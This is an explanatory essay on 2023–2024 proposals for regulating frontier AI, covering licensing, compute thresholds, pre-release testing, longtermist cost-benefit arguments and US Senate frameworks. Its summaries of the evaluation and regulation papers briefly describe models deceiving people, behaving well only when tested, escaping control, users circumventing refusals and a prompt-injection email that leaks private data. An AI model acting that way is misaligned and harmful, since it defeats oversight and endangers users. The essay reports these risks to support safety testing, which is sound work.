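6. Require especially strict testing, including some by an independent auditor.
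7. Fund specific kinds of research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), interpretability (understanding how they work inside) and model evaluation.
8. Fund research on defensive information security.
9. Create a narrow exemption from antitrust law, so that developers can work together on safety and security.
10. Require reports of certain kinds of AI incidents.
11. Clarify developers' liability for concrete harms.
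12. Create ways to shut down large computing clusters and training runs quickly.

Some of the ideas depend on others. If the government does not track chips, a developer can escape the other rules by training a model on an undeclared cluster. Muehlhauser argued that the government would find it hard to enforce information security without requiring a licence to develop models. He warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them could do more harm than good. None was ready to use, although experts had begun to draft the details of most.

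Despite Muehlhauser's disclaimer, the list was more than a private opinion, though it was not Open Philanthropy's policy. Potential grantees could learn from it what he, as the official in charge of the foundation's AI governance grants, favoured. He also asked readers who could offer skills, contacts or money to develop or promote the ideas to fill in a form, and told them that some other Open Philanthropy employees would see the answers.

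### What OpenAI and Microsoft asked for in May

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. He proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. He also wanted companies to test models internally and externally before release and to publish the results, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Elsewhere in his evidence he suggested a combination of "licensing or registration requirements", which is weaker because under registration alone the government would only learn that a model exists.

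Altman said lawmakers could set the threshold by computing power, but he preferred to set it by capability. He was reluctant to name the capabilities that concerned him when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him, according to The Washington Times (2023). His reluctance illustrates why many proposals used computing power instead.

Six days later, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). For systems far more capable than existing ones, they proposed an international authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would cover projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without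 licences or audits. They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. Their proposal would therefore have placed much lighter rules on the products OpenAI was selling than on future systems. OpenAI also told the Commerce Department that licensing might be necessary for future models, according to Search Engine Journal.

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), dated 25 May, contains the most detailed of the companies' proposals. Microsoft endorsed Altman's call for a licensing regime and asked for a new agency to run it. A developer would need a licence to train or deploy a highly capable model. To get one, it would have to give advance notice of large training runs, assess the risks and have internal and external experts test the model before release. The operators of the data centres would also need licences and might have to report computing use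 that looked like a large training run. Microsoft called a compute threshold the "best option on offer today", but wanted governments to replace it soon with one based on capabilities.

These two licences closely resemble the ones for models and clusters on Muehlhauser's list, published a month earlier. The resemblance does not show that Microsoft borrowed them, because Muehlhauser said he had not invented them. Microsoft also had a commercial stake in the rules, since it sold cloud computing and had built the Iowa data centre where OpenAI developed GPT-4. The rules would have constrained its own business but might have burdened smaller competitors more. Microsoft said that firms other than the largest cloud providers should be able to qualify for a data centre licence.

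### Dangerous capabilities and alignment

In late May, a paper by Shevlane and colleagues tried to establish what AI models should be tested for. A law that requires testing is of little use without that knowledge. Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at AI companies: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, and Jack Clark at Anthropic. Others came from two longtermist-funded groups, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

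"Model evaluation for extreme risks" divides tests of AI models into two kinds. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model can cause extreme harm, while an alignment evaluation measures whether it tends to do so. For example, the ability to break into a bank's computers is a dangerous capability. Whether the model would break in without being asked, or would help a criminal who asked it to, is a question of alignment. Extreme harm means, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption on the scale of a war between states.

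The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities:

- finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating them
- planning and acting effectively in politics
- acquiring or building weapons
- making long-term plans
- developing other AI systems
- recognizing its own situation, including whether it is undergoing a test
- escaping human control and spreading copies of itself

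As a rule of thumb, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm when misused or misaligned. Passing an alignment test does not change that classification. To release such a model, the developer would need very strong evidence of alignment and strong controls against misuse.

Alignment is harder to test because good behaviour in an experiment may not carry over to other situations. A model may say that it does not mind being shut down, but this gives little indication of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it. A model that can recognize a test might also behave well only during the test. Developers could cause a similar problem by training a model to pass the tests. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and suggests that auditors keep some of their tests private.

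Shevlane and colleagues want testing to begin well before release. Developers would test smaller models before a large training run, repeat the tests during it, and delay or pause the run if the results were worrying enough. Testing would continue after release, because users discover abilities that the developer missed. The paper also raises the possibility of requiring a minimum testing period before release and testing models that a company uses only internally.

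They suggested that governments track dangerous capabilities, invest in independent testing, require outside audits of highly capable models and make clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks. They were more cautious about licensing, writing only that "mature governance regimes" could require an auditor or regulator to approve a risky training run. In their unusual use of "incident reporting", an incident could be an alarming test result, which a developer would share with regulators or other developers before anyone suffered harm. But they acknowledged that such reports might reveal a company's progress and lead its competitors to rush.

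### Three reasons to regulate frontier models

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out the fullest plan of the period. Eight of its 24 authors had positions at AI companies or their research arms: four at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere For AI. Another had contributed while contracting for OpenAI. Three of the six main authors were company employees. Other authors worked for longtermist-funded groups, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and CNAS.

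The same people also appear in several of the documents. Seven of the July paper's 24 authors had co-written the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. Jade Leung and Miles Brundage, both among the 24, are named in the acknowledgements of OpenAI's post on superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Jack Clark gave feedback on the July paper. Counting the documents as independent support for the same ideas is therefore misleading, as is crediting those ideas to the funders or the companies alone. The 24 authors also did not all agree, and they note that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

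Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. They did not think that existing models had such capabilities, but they included models that "could" have them because they wanted some rules to apply before anyone knew whether the next generation did. They argue that three problems make these models unusually hard to regulate.

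They call one of these the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear suddenly. The authors' examples are unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. People can also make a model more capable after its release by training it further on specialized data, connecting it to a search engine or asking it to reason step by step. A test before release may therefore underestimate what the model can later do.

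The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably control how a model behaves once people are using it. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send the recipient's private data to the attacker. In other cases the harm depends on context that the developer cannot see, since the same writing skill can produce a company newsletter or propaganda.

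Dangerous models can spread quickly, which "Frontier AI Regulation" called the proliferation problem. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. Thieves could also take a model before its release, and competitors often match a new result within one or two years. The paper described open release as an important public good in general, but said that developers might have to withhold dangerous frontier models until they could deploy them safely.

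Because of these problems, the authors concluded that rules for particular uses, such as policing or power grids, would not be enough, and that regulators would also have to intervene during a model's development and after its release.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for regulation, one of which is a process for setting safety standards. Developers, academics, safety and ethics experts, and consumer representatives would write the standards, starting from practices companies had already tried. Governments could later make them legally binding.

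Regulators would also need enough information about what developers are doing. To get it, governments could require companies to register and report, order audits and protect whistleblowers. Because this information would be valuable to thieves, the paper recommended that regulators collect only what they needed and guard it closely.

The remaining building block was compliance. The mildest option was voluntary certification, which the paper described as unlikely to be enough. A supervisory authority could go further by publicly naming companies that broke the rules, fining them or barring them from the market. Companies might also have to report accidents above a certain severity. The strongest option was to require companies to hold a licence.

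The paper suggests four minimum standards. Developers should assess each model's dangerous capabilities and how well they can control it, and have outside experts examine it. They should use a fixed procedure to set the conditions of release according to the assessed risk. After release, they should watch for new information and repeat a lighter version of the assessment, for example every three months.

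The procedure for release would have four levels:

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that can summarize the scientific literature but cannot produce new insights | Limit access to the weights and monitor it, perhaps for 12 months |
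| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Check users' identities, restrict further training and prohibit some uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce reliably | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Do not release it, secure it against theft and consider deleting it |

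Anderljung and colleagues expected stricter standards for frontier models to follow later. Developers might have to avoid large jumps in capability between models, predict a model's capabilities before training it, and adopt the best available alignment and security methods. They admitted that many of these practices were still at an early stage.

### The conditional case for licensing

"Frontier AI Regulation" said licensing would be justified only for the riskiest activities, if evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other forms of regulation seemed inadequate. It did not propose licensing the models of 2023, because that could have burdened developers out of proportion to the risk. Its support for licensing was weaker than that of Muehlhauser, Microsoft or RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, whom it quotes in favour of a licensing regime.

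If those conditions were met, a government could require a licence for deployment, development or both. A deployment licence would work like drug approval, with the developer showing that the model met the safety standards before releasing it widely. But this would come too late if someone stole the model first, or if the developer used a dangerous model internally without releasing it. A development licence could cover these cases by requiring good security and a risk assessment before training. The paper notes that the United States already requires permission for some risky research. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

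Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their plan could concentrate power in the few companies that obtained licences, and that a government could abuse its control over the technology. They also warned that regulators who relied on the companies for expertise might come to favour them, and that developers might move to countries with weaker rules. They therefore wanted governments to invest first in standards, testing methods and expert staff.

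The paper also left open which models to regulate. Some of its authors preferred to cover any project that aimed at new and broad capabilities, such as one that used more training compute than any deployed system, because nobody would then have to prove in advance that the model might be dangerous. An appendix suggests 10^26 FLOP as a possible compute threshold, without definitely recommending it, and estimated that this was probably more than anyone had yet used. The October 2023 executive order used the same number. But the paper was still being revised in November 2023, so the July text needs to be checked before the match is treated as evidence of influence.

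### How the proposals compare

Later in July, CNAS (2023) put several of the same ideas to the US government. It recommended setting thresholds for frontier models, tracking the data centres able to train them, and checking the identity of customers who used large amounts of compute.

The documents overlap most on testing before release, which they all supported in some form. None proposed a safety institute, and the agencies they described would have had stronger powers than an institute, to license, inspect or punish. The suggestions closest to an institute were that governments track dangerous capabilities, from Shevlane and colleagues, and help develop testing methods, from Anderljung and colleagues. In the table, "hedged" marks a proposal made only tentatively or on certain conditions, and "split" marks one on which the authors disagreed.

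| Document | Licensing | Compute threshold | Pre-deployment evaluation | Incident reporting | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, letter, March | No, but a pause of at least six months | No figure; track large pools of compute | Outside audits of safety protocols | No | No, but new regulators |
| Future of Life Institute, policy paper, April | In effect, through certification and conditions on access to compute | Yes, for the agencies to set | Yes, by accredited auditors | Yes, through national records | No, but national agencies with enforcement powers |
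| Muehlhauser, April (all hedged) | Yes, for models and chip clusters | Yes, with $1 billion of compute as an example | Yes, partly by an independent auditor | Yes, often confidential | No |
| OpenAI, May, including Altman's testimony | Yes, for future models; hedged in places as "licensing or registration" | Hedged: Altman preferred a capability threshold | Yes, internal and external | Not in its post on superintelligence | No, but an international inspectorate |
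| Microsoft, May | Yes, for models and data centres | Hedged: a temporary measure | Yes, internal and external | Partly: licensees share safety information with the regulator | No, but a licensing agency |
| Shevlane and colleagues, May | Hedged: possible approval of risky training runs in "mature" regimes | No | Yes, the main proposal | Yes, for alarming test results | No, but governments track capabilities |
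| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Hedged: only for the highest risks, if other rules seem inadequate | Hedged: 10^26 FLOP as one option; split on how to define frontier models | Yes, with outside experts | Hedged: possible duty to report serious accidents | No, but a supervisory authority and public support for testing |

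## How the proposals were justified: future generations, public safety and national security

Open Philanthropy explained its AI grants differently to different readers. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) told people familiar with effective altruism that the grants belonged to a "longtermism-motivated portfolio". Some months earlier, he had described the same grants to a general audience in an Open Philanthropy post that opened with the Nunn-Lugar Act, dealt mainly with catastrophic risk and mentioned longtermism only in footnotes. The people who put proposals to governments in 2023 mostly did not mention longtermism.

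### The reasons given in public

In his April 2023 list, Muehlhauser argued that "ambitious and thoughtful regulation is warranted" when half the experts on a technology see a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He offered his twelve ideas as ways to reduce existential risk. He did not mention future generations, but he referred readers to *Most Important Century*, an essay series by his colleague Holden Karnofsky, for background on his views.

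On 30 May the Center for AI Safety declared in a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organizers wrote that they hoped to "open up discussion" and that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

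Because the statement gives no reasons, people with different ethical views could sign it. Someone who cares only about people alive today could sign it because extinction would kill about 8 billion of them, while a longtermist could sign it mainly for the sake of people not yet born.

Anderljung and colleagues based their case on "severe risks to public safety", meaning physical harm or disruption to society on a global scale. They do not mention future generations in their abstract, executive summary or definition of frontier models.

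RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, adapted his reasons to each committee. In March 2023 he told the Senate's homeland security committee about new cyber and biological weapons and about competition from China (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). In April he told an Armed Services subcommittee that such weapons were what "keeps me up at night" (transcript of Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). By June he was stressing trade, telling the House science committee that a major accident could cost the United States its lead in AI and that many companies wanted oversight because "It's good for business" (Matheny, 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). He also proposed to that committee that companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, and justified this as a way to prevent misuse.

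Matheny did not mention future generations in his March or June testimony, but he had made the longtermist argument 16 years earlier. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), he wrote that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if the risk was very low, because it would preserve all future human lives.

| Source | Audience | Reason given | Future generations? |
|---|---|---|---|
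| Matheny, 2007 | Risk researchers | "the value of all future human lives" | Yes |
| Muehlhauser, 2021 | Longtermists | "longtermism-motivated" | Yes, through longtermism |
| Matheny, March 2023 | Senate | "grave security challenges" | No |
| Muehlhauser, April 2023 | Public | "existential risk" | No |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Public | "the risk of extinction from AI" | No |
| Matheny, June 2023 | House | "good for business" | No |
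| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Policymakers | "severe risks to public safety" | Not in the abstract, summary or definition |

### The longtermist calculation

The expected benefit of making a disaster less likely is the reduction in its probability, Δp, multiplied by the value of what it would destroy, V:

expected benefit = Δp × V

Longtermists get very large answers because they include everyone who might live in the future in V. Beckstead, Singer and Wage think the worst thing about extinction would be that there would be "no future generations".

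Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, did the calculation for biological threats. They assumed that extinction would destroy 10^16 future years of life, and that spending $250 billion would remove 1% of the existing risk. They used three models of that risk, and the one with the highest estimates put it between 0.0005 and 0.02 over a century. At the bottom of that range, 1 in 2,000, the calculation is:

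Δp = 0.0005 × 0.01 = 0.000005

Δp × V = 0.000005 × 10^16 = 5 × 10^10 life-years

$250 billion ÷ (5 × 10^10) = $5 per life-year

The risk was lower in the other two models, which raised the cost to between $18 and $1,600 per life-year. For disasters that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people, the estimated cost was $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year, even assuming that the same money would cut the risk of those disasters by 20%.

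Almost all the benefit in the extinction case goes to people who do not yet exist. If V includes only the 8 billion people alive today, with 50 years of life each, the same $250 billion saves 2 million life-years in expectation, at $125,000 per life-year.

V is also large enough to justify spending that few voters would pay higher taxes for. If a year of life is worth $100,000, for example, cutting the risk of losing 10^16 life-years by one in a billion is worth $1 trillion. Shulman and Thornley therefore argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments cannot base their policy on this reasoning. They add that many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed.

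### The case from people now alive

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. The 2024 version of their paper lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, so this argument also comes from someone connected to the funder.

They apply the method that US agencies already use to judge safety rules. Economists estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That total is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

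Suppose that a country has 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States, and that a policy cuts the risk of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million a life, the benefit is:

330,000,000 × 0.001 = 330,000 expected lives

330,000 × $10 million = $3.3 trillion

Shulman and Thornley make more cautious assumptions. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population below 9 billion, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade would then save at least 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They assume the government pays at once but gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already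 alive, a benefit of $517 billion, while the policies would cost less than $400 billion.

The benefits are more than 20 times the cost under assumptions they consider more realistic: a cut of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

However, very little of this money is for AI. The listed costs add up to $319.6 billion, of which up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. Most of the rest would pay for pandemic measures such as prototype vaccines and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. These measures can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. They could prevent another pandemic like COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, whereas AI has not caused a disaster on that scale.

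Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of AI measures that consist of research and policy work. A licensing system might cost the government little but delay useful products, and they do not estimate the loss from such delays. Their figures therefore support public funding of AI safety more directly than they support licensing.

### The dispute over probabilities

For the size of the risk, Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next century, Ord gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is:

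1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly, this risk is about 1.85% per decade. An average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The paper describes the AI estimates as the most speculative.

The 0.1-percentage-point reduction rests on even less evidence. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit what we now know, and find it plausible that their policies would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This is a judgment, though they call it a low bar. If the true reduction were half as large, the benefit on their cautious assumptions would fall below the $400 billion cost.

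Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory, so they have to guess. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, people trained in forecasting who usually have strong records.

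A forecaster's track record does not help much in judging forecasts of such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, reliably showing that the first was better would take about a hundred million forecasts. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high because people who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast its risks.

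Their objection is partly political. They argue that a government must justify limits on people's freedom with more than a guess. The objection applies to cost-benefit analysis as well as longtermism, because with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development. They prefer that governments adopt policies that do good even if the risk is negligible.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that putting probabilities on unique or rare events can still be useful for policy. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argued that forecasts let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good reason to forecast AI's abilities, since people can check those forecasts within a few years, but a weaker one for forecasting extinction. Uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restricting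 AI development would probably raise the risk, since that is also a prediction about something unprecedented.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief, Lohn (2026) agrees that probability is a poor tool here but wants to replace it with better numbers. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides seen, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could, but someone who had to give a single probability might say one in three. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, because an expert who estimates 25% could know a lot or almost nothing. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of CSET, so doubts about these probabilities also come from within its network.

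How much the dispute matters depends on the cost of the policy. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI research is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe over the decade by about 0.0015 percentage points. The superforecasters' median works out to roughly 0.05% per decade, so the research would have to remove about 3% of that risk. A restriction that cost the economy $400 billion would have to lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which is more than the superforecasters' entire median estimate and about a sixth of the AI experts'. This comparison is rough, because it counts only American lives and the forecasts cover only extinction, but it suggests that cheap research is much easier to defend than expensive restrictions.

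### What longtermism would add

A government that accepted the longtermist argument would also pay for things that do little for people alive today. The main example in Shulman and Thornley is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization. The government might also cut pensions and medical care to fund prevention, or pay researchers to stay out of risky fields.

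Shulman and Thornley think governments should build refuges only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. An average of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year. They argue that going much further would add little safety, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and because measures overlap. For example, if two policies would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25.

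This argument is less convincing if the only effective protection against AI turns out to be expensive. If making advanced AI safe required stopping its development for decades, longtermists might accept that even if it failed a cost-benefit analysis.

### Why the proposers left future generations out

The longtermist case was selectively emphasized rather than secret, though some of the evidence is consistent with concealment. Open Philanthropy told longtermists plainly what it told the general public in footnotes, and it renamed its longtermism team. A senator who heard Matheny testify in 2023 would not have learned that he had once counted all future lives when valuing the prevention of extinction. However, the post, the footnotes and Matheny's paper were all public.

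Coalition-building explains more of the evidence. Muehlhauser estimated in 2021 that only a few thousand people worldwide considered themselves primarily longtermist. He wrote that the vast majority of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking had supported people who, as far as he knew, did not sympathize with longtermism and might never have heard of it. Such people had no longtermist motive to hide. The extinction statement also brought together company executives and academics who did not need to agree on why extinction would be bad.

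The proposers may also not have needed longtermism, since fear of biological weapons is reason enough to test a model that might help make them. In surveys reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), a duty to protect future generations was among the reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad. Yet American respondents ranked reducing extinction risk sixth out of eight public issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Advocates who wanted quick action therefore had good reason to talk about more familiar threats.

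Leaving out the future may still have lost the proposers some support. In experiments reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), the share of people who considered extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone, rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. But Coleman and colleagues found that making the scale of extinction more vivid did not make people prioritize it more over other public issues.

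## Licensing in Congress, 2023 to 2024

Congressional staff heard about licensing privately before any senator proposed it publicly. In an email on 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND said he had shared his licensing plan with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties", according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Alstott, who had worked in the Biden White House alongside Jason Matheny, sent the email to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He stressed that the plan was "not a RAND report", and a RAND spokesperson told Politico that Alstott wanted it kept private because it was not yet final.

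On the day of the email, Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, "I think we need a licensing regime", as MeriTalk reported. RAND's support for licensing was therefore public, but Alstott circulated the plan privately, so outsiders cannot easily compare its wording with the texts that senators published later.

In June, Matheny again recommended licensing, this time to the House science committee. Dewey Murdick, the executive director of CSET, said at the same hearing that the country might need a new agency "to license AI software". Open Philanthropy was a major funder of both CSET and Matheny's organization, RAND, so the two opinions were not independent.

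### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The best-known appeal for licensing came from a company, in Sam Altman of OpenAI's testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence. Altman agreed that AI tools should need one too, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

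Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, also supported an agency. He wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs before a company released a system to 100 million people. His examples of harm included election lies, false accusations and bad medical advice, so he had reasons unrelated to extinction risk for wanting licensing.

Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators. She would say only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover so many uses of AI, and pointed out that a rule requiring labels on AI-generated images would not need one. Altman replied that he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems, "not for what these models are capable of today". This position was easier to defend,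 but because he said such systems might take a long time to arrive, it gave Congress little reason to act quickly.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation in September 2023. It would have required licences for companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" (its example was GPT-4) and for those developing models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It set no compute threshold, so it would have covered products already in use, including the kind that Altman thought did not need a licence.

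To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risks, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. An independent oversight body would run the system, audit applicants and publish a database of incidents. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff would make it harder for the industry to capture the body.

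The senators did not specify whether a company would need the licence before training a model or only before releasing it, or what test result would justify a refusal. One sentence in their proposal requires companies only to "register", which is a much weaker duty than obtaining a licence if the body has to accept every registration.

The rest of the framework mostly covered familiar harms, including deepfakes, election interference, privacy violations and dangers to children. It did not mention extinction or loss of control over AI. Although Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow in his office, the framework reads more like a consumer protection plan than the proposals from longtermist-funded groups.

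Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The licensing plan never got beyond a framework, and Senator Hawley's office still described it as one during the next Congress. By then the two senators had moved on to other AI bills. One of these would require testing before release, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

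### The Romney framework and the bill that followed

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower system. It would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The text, in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), sets out different duties for three stages:

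- Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware would check who their customers were and report large purchases or uses.
- Developers would notify the government before training a covered model, protect it from theft and build in safeguards.
- Before releasing the model, developers would need a licence, which would depend only on their safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

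The licences would come in tiers. A developer could release a low-risk model openly, but might have to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. The senators offered four choices for the licensing body: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of existing agencies like the one that reviews foreign investments.

Senator Reed's office justified the framework by citing the danger that terrorists or foreign adversaries would misuse AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) praised the framework in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), but asked the senators to also cover the danger of AI escaping human control, a long-standing concern of the institute. The senators left that danger out of the bill they introduced that December.

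There is some evidence that RAND influenced these senators. Alstott testified about AI and biological weapons to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee in September 2023, and Romney said that testimony from him and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The bill's findings cite a hearing that month, evidently the same one, as evidence that the government might lack the powers to respond. The hearing helped the senators make their case, but this does not show that Alstott supplied the bill's design. The senators took the 10^26 threshold from the October 2023 executive order.

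The four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on 19 December. The bill no longer required a licence. Developers would run a government-designed evaluation, then send the results and a written notice to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could review the model and would have 90 days to finish. It could prohibit release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security.

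A developer could now release a model without waiting for permission unless the government prohibited it, although the Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation. The tiers were also gone, so the office's only explicit power over a release was to prohibit it.

The penalties were severe. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Owners would also have to report any data centre with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, a centre of exactly that size would reach the threshold for a covered model in under two weeks:

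10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, called the bill "the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI systems". But Congress ended its session 15 days later, Romney retired, and it lapsed without a vote.

### How approval would work at each stage

Neither framework explained in detail how an agency would decide whether a model was safe enough. *Certified Safe* (2024) tries to fill this gap with a scheme for "approval regulation", its term for licensing each product based on safety tests. The scheme borrows mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It would cover models that developers plan to train with more than 10^26 operations, and a new regulator within the Department of Energy would administer it.

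| Stage | What the developer does | What the regulator decides | What they must be able to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Reports how much compute it intends to use | Whether the project needs approval | Planned compute |
| Before training | Submits the design, a timeline, predicted capabilities, and safety and security measures | Whether training may begin | Likely capabilities and the security of the data centre |
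| Training | Tests saved versions of the model and plans the final tests | What the model must achieve before release, and whether to pause training | Actual capabilities compared with the predictions |
| Before release | Runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | Whether to allow release, and on what conditions | Worst-case behaviour in the planned setting |
| After release | Repeats tests and reports incidents | Whether to fine the developer or withdraw approval | New abilities and actual harms |

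Approval before training is meant to prevent theft and secret use of the model, since a check just before release may come too late. The developer would predict how well the model would perform at several points in training. If the model greatly exceeded the predictions, the regulator could demand stronger security or stop the training run.

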